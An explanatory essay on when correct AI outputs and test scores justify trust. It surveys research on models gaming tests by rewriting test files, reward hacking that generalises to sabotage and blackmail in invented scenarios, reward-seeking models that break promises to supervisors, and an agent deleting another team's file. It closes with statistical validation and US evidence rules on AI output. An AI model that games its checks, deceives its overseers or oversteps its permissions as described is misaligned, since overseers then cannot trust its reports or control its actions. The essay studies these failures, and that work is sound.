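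The open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in about 9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After LoRA training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's weights without LoRA. The effect also depended heavily on the surrounding text. The researchers had trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's standard system prompt, and when they asked about animals without that prompt, the rate fell from 50 percent to 13 percent.

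*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports similar limits. Full fine-tuning did not pass on a preference in any of three open models. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into updates, also mattered. Students trained with the simplest optimizer fitted the teacher's numbers about as well as those trained with Adam, a more elaborate one, but only Adam reliably passed on the preference. These results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of a student's change but not that the change will be visible.

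These results make it less likely that a large developer's main training run picks up another model's preferences from stray lists of numbers. They are less reassuring for the many people who use LoRA. They also leave the strongest early results partly unexplained, because those came from OpenAI models that researchers could fine-tune only through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's fine-tuning method. The results also don't apply to the experiment with the 146 honest solutions, where much of the transfer probably went through readable reasoning.

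### When a shortcut spreads to other behavior

The data discussed so far met the researchers' screening standard. In other experiments, the checker itself accepts bad answers, and the model learns something broader than the shortcut. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to bad behavior in unrelated situations.

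The Anthropic team also found a simple way to limit the spread, called inoculation prompting. They added a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still hacked, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that described some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then put the trained models into invented scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse across these and other tests. Models that had hacked just as much, but under a prompt saying "Reward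 hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case," scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

In the earlier experiment, honest solutions became harmful training data when the researchers deleted a prompt that invited cheating, whereas here a prompt that permits cheating makes dishonest solutions less harmful. In both cases, what the model learns from a text depends on the request that appears to have produced it.

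Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model's answers came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that had learned to hack without such documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. How a model describes a behavior may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from practicing it.

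The link between cheating on tests and blackmail looks real in some models under some conditions, but nobody yet knows which conditions matter most. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models usually learned to hack but only sometimes became more broadly misaligned. Average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked for hacking, the opposite of Anthropic's result, though Golechha and colleagues say the rates were too low and too uncertain to conclude much from this. Training that leaves models to discover the exploits themselves has also produced models that often hack rewards but show essentially no wider misbehavior.

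Inoculation may also hide some of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples along with prompts that excused them. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when a new prompt resembled the one from training, sometimes even when it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its models.

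Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish dish, 20 percent of the total, was deliberately poisoned. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. A developer who asked only about the road trip would conclude that the data had done no harm.

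### What a correctness filter lets through

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces how a few bad examples survive a common filter. The task is a number game in which the model must reach a target using each given number once. For example, it can reach 29 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 8 + 5. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. Since the model can edit both, it can cheat by changing the target to 16 and answering 3 + 5 + 8, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers could always tell a true solution from a cheat, but they trained only on whether the test passed.

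The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. After fine-tuning on this set, other models still almost never cheated, but most learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time. Neither learned to cheat when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning.

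The models were not equally susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models had cheating rates below 20 percent. To test whether these models had been trained on too few cheats, the researchers built sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the resistant models, reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent at all three proportions, though more slowly at 5 percent. The examples also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. A model trained on o4-mini's cheats almost always rewrote the test, while one that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target.

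A filter like this one can make contamination worse. About 190 of the 15,599 solutions, or 1.2 percent, were cheats. Nearly all the honest attempts passed too, so discarding failures hardly changed that share. If the problems had been harder and only a fifth of the honest attempts had succeeded, all 190 cheats would still have passed, alongside roughly 3,200 honest solutions. Cheats would then have made up almost 6 percent of the total, and probably more in practice, because o4-mini cheated when it was stuck. The filter therefore protects least on the hardest problems, where developers may have the most reason to want a stronger model's solutions.

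A better test would solve that problem, because all those cheats were wrong under the game's true rules. It would not have helped with the 146 coding solutions, which were already honest. A developer would have to screen the reasoning behind them too, and might still miss a good deal because most of it looked innocent. Even someone who carefully read every word of the dolphin paraphrases would find almost nothing to remove.

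Screening by correctness can still help. Honest solutions reduced hacking when the prompt stayed in place, and in the two GPT-4.1 models even without the prompt. But the filter only compares each item with the right answer, while what a model learns also depends on how the items, as a group, differ from what the model would have written anyway.

Some of that difference may be detectable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests examining gradients, the directions in which the data would push a model's internal numbers, to find signals that no reader could see. Gisler and colleagues expect that tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them may work where inspecting the content does not. In the coding experiment, the most useful information about the 146 solutions was the system prompt used to generate them. The developer could easily have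 saved it when the model wrote the solutions, but nobody could have recovered it with certainty from the programs afterwards.

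## What do past correct answers tell you about the next one?

When nobody has recorded how an answer was produced, people tend to infer from a correct answer that the method was probably sound. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly the correct answer supports that conclusion.

Suppose a model reaches 70 percent of its answers by a sound method that is right 95 percent of the time, and the rest by an unsound method that is right with probability u. One of its answers turns out to be correct. The chance that the sound method produced it is

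P(sound | correct) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × u).

| What the unsound method does | u | Chance of a sound method after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on a yes/no question | 0.5 | about 82% |
| Guesses among a hundred possible answers | 0.01 | over 99% |
| Uses a shortcut that works on the test | 0.95 | 70% |

In the last row, the correct answer is no evidence of a sound method, because the shortcut produces correct answers just as often. More correct answers may help rule out guessing, but not a shortcut that keeps working. If the model uses the same method throughout, five correct answers in a row to yes/no questions raise the chance of a sound method to 98 percent, because guessing is unlikely to get all five right. Five or even fifty correct answers to questions where the shortcut works leave the chance at 70 percent. The model that copied from problem IDs could have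 kept getting full marks until somebody changed the IDs.

### Correct answers with flawed working

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics. Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning behind 26 percent of the correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The solution gives the correct answer, two weighings, but it starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. Even genuine coins would not balance in that weighing (3 grams against 8), so the deductions that follow have no support.

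Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report something close to the opposite. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tried. But such mismatches were common when models had to pick the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26 percent of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34 percent, and a small model built for such judging with 44 percent. In one example, a model rightly prefers the first of two accounts of the French Revolution, but says that both are accurate and that the first has a better structure. The human reviewer had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

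Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows of the table to the number of possible answers. A model choosing between two responses will often be right by luck, while a model that reasons badly about a math problem will rarely reach the one correct number. This explanation is convincing for the two-way choices, but it cannot explain why the two math findings differ, since both involve problems with many possible answers.

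Difficulty is probably part of the reason. Ye and colleagues use a simple model in which a share α of the attempts contain sound reasoning, which always gives the right answer, and the others are right with a small probability ε. The flawed share of the correct answers is then

ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α)).

Suppose ε is 5 percent for both easy and hard problems. On easy problems, where 90 percent of attempts are sound, only 0.6 percent of correct answers come from flawed attempts. On hard problems, where 20 percent of attempts are sound, 17 percent do. A flawed attempt is no more likely to reach the correct answer by luck on a hard problem, but hard problems have far fewer sound attempts and many more flawed ones.

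Human checking supports this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. For the model they compared across three sets of problems, the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning rose with difficulty. That share was also higher when they counted a problem as solved if any one of many attempts gave the right answer, since more attempts give more chances to be right by luck.

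In the same study, AI models, including GPT-4o, did poorly when asked to find the flawed solutions. That is a reason to distrust both of the conflicting figures, since Claude judged one set of math solutions and Gemini the other. Both had reference solutions to compare against, but one may have been stricter. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. The human checkers ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer, whereas other researchers count them.

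A large number of possible answers also offers little protection if the model has seen the answer before. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that wander for several lines and then suddenly state the correct result. They made a small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33 to 73 percent of the problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83 percent of the problems where the model had made one of these sudden jumps. On one of the benchmarks, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 percent of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized many of the answers, in which case u is much higher than the number of possible answers suggests.

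They also tried leading models of 2025 on 32 problems for which every correct answer from their small model had relied on flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of the 25 from o4-mini. Because the researchers picked the problems for this weakness, the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### A run of correct answers

Someone who relies on a model every day may not care how it reached last week's answers as long as the next one is right. Suppose the model gets a share p of cases wrong, and a tester checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which a clean run becomes unlikely, set this equal to 5 percent:

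(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3/n, the tester would have found at least one mistake with a probability of 95 percent or more.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct answers needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
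| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If a person needs five minutes to check an answer, three million checks take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. One wrong answer raises the number of checks needed to about 4.7 million.

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

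AI models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and ask them questions faster than users would. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But they add that somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For answers that people cannot easily check, this step is likely to take the most effort.

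Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same difficulty in terms of prediction. An observer with no other information has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Similarly, after a thousand correct answers in a row, the odds are roughly even that the next thousand will all be correct.

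To be more confident than this, the observer needs another reason to trust the program, such as the way its makers built it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this would help much. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still about 8 percent, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones. Good development and good test results together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

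Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt was about whether the testing equipment worked and whether the program that marked the results was right. They were also disappointed that the industry had gathered so little evidence about whether its recommended practices made software safer. Process-based assurance for AI has the same weakness, since even a respectable process fails at some rate and somebody has to measure that rate.

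### When new cases differ from the tests

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a model answers 3,000 test questions without a mistake, which bounds its error rate on such questions at about 0.1 percent. In use, a tenth of the questions are of a kind that never came up in the test. The test doesn't show how the model handles those, so it could get all of them wrong. That puts the bound on its overall error rate at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10 percent, and another 30,000 correct answers to questions of the old kind would hardly lower it.

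A shortcut makes this worse because it often fails on the cases that the test left out. One well-known AI system for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. Because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, this worked well on further scans from the same hospitals, but it could be expected to work much less well at a new one.

Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

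### When grading changes the behavior

Test results also mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model may learn similar behavior from training that rewards it for satisfying a grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an attempt to measure reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it gives the same answers as a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

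The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the roles were reversed. Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish the task.

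The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Someone who tested the late version only with the documents about honesty would have thought it fairly honest.

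In other tests the conflict was over harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, includes a cruder example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

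The method has some support, because when researchers trained a model to please one particular party, the method correctly identified that party. Its figures still need care. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they discussed honesty so much. o3 is also an old model by now, so readers shouldn't take 87 percent as the rate for a product on sale. The trend during training is more worrying, because developers have kept increasing the amount of reinforcement learning.

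Test results vary widely between released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

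The two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a developer's record with one model is weak evidence about another. Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample. Repeating each one several times shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but provides little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could be prone to cheat in up to 11 percent of similar situations, at 95 percent confidence.

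The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skills. It used an automatic monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its results as lower bounds. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. Tests for cheating are also graded, and if a model recognized such a test and behaved better because of it, its score would look too good. Nothing suggests that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent, but readers can't rule it out from the score alone.

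### A pure drug from a bad factory

Drug makers cannot test every tablet, because testing destroys it. The US Food and Drug Administration gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million. If all 100 pass, up to 3 percent of the batch, or 60,000 tablets, could still be defective by the rule of three. If the sample came from one well-mixed part of the batch, that figure may be too low.

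American law regulates the factory as well as the tablets. Since 1962, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker's methods, facilities or controls fall short of "current good manufacturing practice", which covers such things as clean equipment, trained staff, written procedures and full records of each batch. The FDA accepts that tablets classed as adulterated under this rule may have nothing wrong with them. The company has still broken the law, because no one, including the company, has good enough grounds for relying on the next tablet.

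The rules also cover what a company does with a bad test result. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal judge ruled that a manufacturer may not simply retest a failed batch until it passes, and must first investigate the failure. A developer who reruns a model until the score looks right, and reports only that score, also leaves the earlier failures unexplained.

This is probably the clearest legal model for judging a correct result by its process when nobody suggests the result was stolen or forced. It works partly because chemists know which steps affect a tablet, such as the temperature or the mixing time, and can measure them. Nobody has a comparable list for training a language model, so a rule that banned every answer from an imperfect process would ban them all. The FDA doesn't apply such a strict rule to drugs either. It can consider a shortage when deciding how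 to act against a factory, and it generally advises patients to keep taking a medicine they need.

### When a low error rate does not justify a verdict

Courts consider the error rates of scientific methods when they apply their rules for expert evidence. But they are often reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone, even one that makes a party's guilt or liability likely.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organizers sue one spectator, about whom nothing else is known. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not, so the organizers should apparently win against him, and against every other spectator too, including the 499 who paid. Even if only one spectator in a thousand had paid, most people would still hesitate to hold a spectator liable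 just for having sat there.

The other standard example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced a woman's car off the road in Massachusetts at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court said the odds might somewhat favor her claim but that this was not enough. Later writers turned the case into a puzzle in which one company owns 80 percent of the town's blue buses. The woman would probably win if a witness who is right 80 percent of the time had seen the company's name on the bus. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells found that people could judge the company equally likely to be responsible with either kind of evidence, yet be much less willing to hold it liable when the evidence was its share of bus traffic.

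In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the missing element is a causal connection. If the company's bus caused the accident, it also caused the witness to say so, but the accident had no effect on how many buses the company owns. Thomson thought that without such a connection a verdict would be true only by luck, and that a court should not impose liability on that basis. Critics can accept the distinction and still ask why a court should care about it when both kinds of evidence lead to the same number of mistakes.

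David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) offer an answer in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. The witness's testimony is sensitive, because she would probably have named another company if that company's bus had hit the car. The market share would have been 80 percent either way. But they think incentives are what matter, and they don't think courts should accept extra mistakes merely to make their verdicts more like knowledge.

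In the rodeo example, the law gives a spectator a reason to buy a ticket only as far as it treats those who pay better than those who don't:

incentive to pay = penalty × [P(liable | did not pay) − P(liable | paid)].

If a court relies on the attendance figures, everyone in the seats is liable, whether or not they bought a ticket. This method may be accurate on average, but it gives nobody a reason to behave well, since a ticket would be a waste of money. If the court relies instead on a witness who is right 80 percent of the time about who climbed the fence, climbing it raises the chance of being held liable by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

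Martin Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, instead considers whether a mistake would need an explanation. If the witness named the wrong company, there must be some explanation, such as that she was lying or the light was poor. If the bus was one of the 20 percent owned by another company, no explanation is needed, because we already knew that some buses were. Smith argues that evidence justifies a verdict only if we would need this kind of explanation if the evidence turned out to be misleading, however low the probability of error.

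DNA matches are the main difficulty for such theories. Suppose the police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database, get one match and have no other evidence. The case against the suspect depends on the chance that an unrelated person would match too. If that chance is one in ten million and 20 million people could have committed the crime, we should expect about two innocent people to match, and the statistic is a poor basis for a conviction. If it is one in a billion, the expected number falls to 0.02 and the suspect is very probably the source. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the English Court of Appeal held that a match of about that strength could be enough on its own for a case to go to a jury.

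An innocent match would be a coincidence that needs no further explanation, so under Smith's theory even the stronger match seems insufficient, which is hard to accept. Sensitivity gives a better account of the example. If somebody else had left the DNA, the suspect's profile would almost certainly not have matched it. The match is a statistic about a trace the criminal left, while the rodeo figures would be the same whatever this spectator had done.

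### An answer tied to the case

The pneumonia system resembles the attendance figures. Suppose 90 percent of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and the system labels them all "pneumonia" because it detects which hospital they came from. It is right 90 percent of the time. But it would have given the same answer if this patient's lungs had been clear, so its answer adds nothing about this patient to what the hospital's records already show. A doctor who already knew the 90 percent figure and became more confident after seeing the system's answer would be counting the same fact twice.

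This objection is about information and does not depend on a theory of justice. It applies whenever somebody combines a model's answer with other evidence, because they need to know what the answer adds. A tester can often find out by changing the relevant fact and seeing whether the answer changes, as the researchers did with the problem IDs and the beliefs about graders. Testing the model on a thousand more scans from the same hospital would not show what its answer adds.

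The incentive argument applies to a narrower set of uses. A weather forecast based entirely on past averages wrongs nobody, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But suppose a university uses a model to detect students who had their essays written for them, and the model relies mainly on which course a student takes. It might be right 95 percent of the time. The university would still accuse honest students on a suspect course, and they would have less reason to write their own essays the next year.

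If a grader in training gave full marks to every answer from a model with a good record, careful and careless answers would get the same score, so training would not favor the careful ones.

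## What do courts and public bodies require of an answer produced by AI?

A judge usually can't tell whether an expert's conclusion is right, since courts call experts on matters that other people know little about. American law therefore has the judge examine how the expert reached the conclusion. For most of the twentieth century, the usual test was whether specialists generally accepted the method. This test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector.

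### *Daubert*, *Joiner* and Rule 702

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. It told judges to consider whether anyone has tested an expert witness's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. The judge's focus must be "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate."

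The Court soon softened that distinction. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions because the mouse study was too unlike the electrician's case to support them. It reasoned that method and conclusion are not entirely distinct, so a conclusion that the data cannot support is a reason to doubt the method.

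Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the text has stated that the party offering the expert must show that each condition is more likely than not met. Many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury as matters of how much weight to give the testimony, according to Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules. Rule 702 does not mention error rates. They are one of several factors in *Daubert*, and a judge can admit testimony based on a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

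### What counts as a known error rate

Forensic examiners long testified with great confidence about methods that few people had tested. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed several of these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. A fingerprint examiner, for example, compares two prints and decides by eye whether they match. Since nobody can inspect that judgment, the council treated the examiner as a black box and wanted studies in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know. It said that experience, training and professional accreditation could not replace such studies.

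The council found only a few that were suitable. The table shows how often examiners declared a match between samples from different sources, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive.

| Study | False matches | Rate | Upper limit at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
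| Firearms, Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The council accepted fingerprint matching as valid, but thought jurors should hear how often it is wrong. It did not accept firearms analysis, because there was only one good study. In most earlier studies, examiners could find the right gun partly by elimination.

Even a measured error rate depends on what the researchers count. The firearms examiners called another 735 comparisons inconclusive. Including those in the total lowers the rate of false matches from 1 in 66 to 1 in 99, although the examiners made the same mistakes. An AI system that can decline difficult questions raises the same problem.

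The Justice Department rejected the council's central demand in 2021, arguing that studies of this design are not the only way to validate a forensic method. That may be true, but the department's position leaves courts with less evidence when an examiner cannot explain a judgment in terms others could check. The council's approach has the advantage of working equally well for people and machines.

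### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on an AI system, but it may not apply when nobody offers an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. According to Bellin's abstract, no rule squarely prevents this (reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

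The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under the 2025 version, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if that rule would have applied to the same evidence given as a person's testimony. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* notes that the proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to ask for public comment, according to CDO Magazine's *US Judicial Committee Seeks Public Input on AI-Generated Evidence* (2025).

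The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many people objected to the term "machine-generated." The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the term would cover surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely admit. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports this objection and a concern that parties would have to hire expensive technical experts.

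Others criticized the rule. The Justice Department wrote that it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, supported the rule's aim but warned that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

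The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed that the problem lay in the future, telling the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also backed the rule, because AI output often functions as expert testimony, according to the College's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

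Commenters disagreed about what could prove an AI system reliable. Some wanted to require an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, and that a future system might be able to validate itself.

### The May 2026 redraft

Under the committee's redraft, a party offering AI output must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but the judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give reasonable notice so that the other side has time to respond.

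"Artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated," with a definition from a 2020 statute that covers machine-based systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is probably still too broad to satisfy the critics, since a car's navigation system predicts arrival times. The exception now covers facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, instead of simple instruments.

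A draft note explains what a judge should examine. If the prosecution offered a face-recognition match from a blurred shop video, the judge would ask whether the training photos adequately represented the population relevant to the case, and whether anyone had tested the system on similarly poor images. The judge would also ask what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody could reproduce or audit the result. Further questions would be whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, whether they and the defense could get access to it, for example through a research license, and whether the defense had received the sort of explanation that a human expert would have to give.

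What a good score means can depend on how representative the test was, and on similar conditions. Suppose a test of 10,000 comparisons produces 100 false matches, an error rate of 1 percent. If 200 of the comparisons involved people over 70, and 20 of those were false matches, the error rate for that group is 10 percent. A 75-year-old defendant would have good reason to object to the 1 percent figure.

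Some systems cannot be explained in the way the redraft prefers. The note attributes this to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself," a poor description of ordinary training. When a system cannot be explained this way, the judge should usually find that the party has not proved the method reliable. The party can still succeed by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

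A low error rate can make up for a missing explanation of the answer, but the judge would usually still hear how the system was trained. The note also allows for proof without any expert, through "convincing validation tests and objective studies." It is unclear how a judge should treat a system with excellent test results but no available explanation and no expert to describe its training. A large language model that a party uses through a company's website could easily be such a system, because the company may not disclose the training data and the party has no way to find out what it was.

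If the judge admits the output, the jury still has to weigh it. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. The opponent could also show that the system had given inconsistent answers before, much as a lawyer can use an absent witness's earlier statements.

### After the redraft

The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before sending the new version out for comment, partly because it wanted to find out whether any rule was needed. It met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes, fabricated recordings that look or sound real. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the panelists, who included staff from OpenAI and Meta, but reports no decision on Rule 707.

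Adoption of Rule 707 has since come to look less likely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, and Bellin's abstract treats the original proposal as having failed at the public comment stage. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI statements instead. If the committee revives Rule 707, the redraft will need another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

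Until then, Rule 702 governs experts who use AI, and judges must handle the remaining cases under more general rules. Judges can already ask the questions in the draft note.

### Ontario's version

Ontario's draft rules for civil cases put more emphasis on disclosure. If a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court may require that party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that the system is valid and reliable. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the drafters were particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and unlawful discrimination. Revised wording was due in November.

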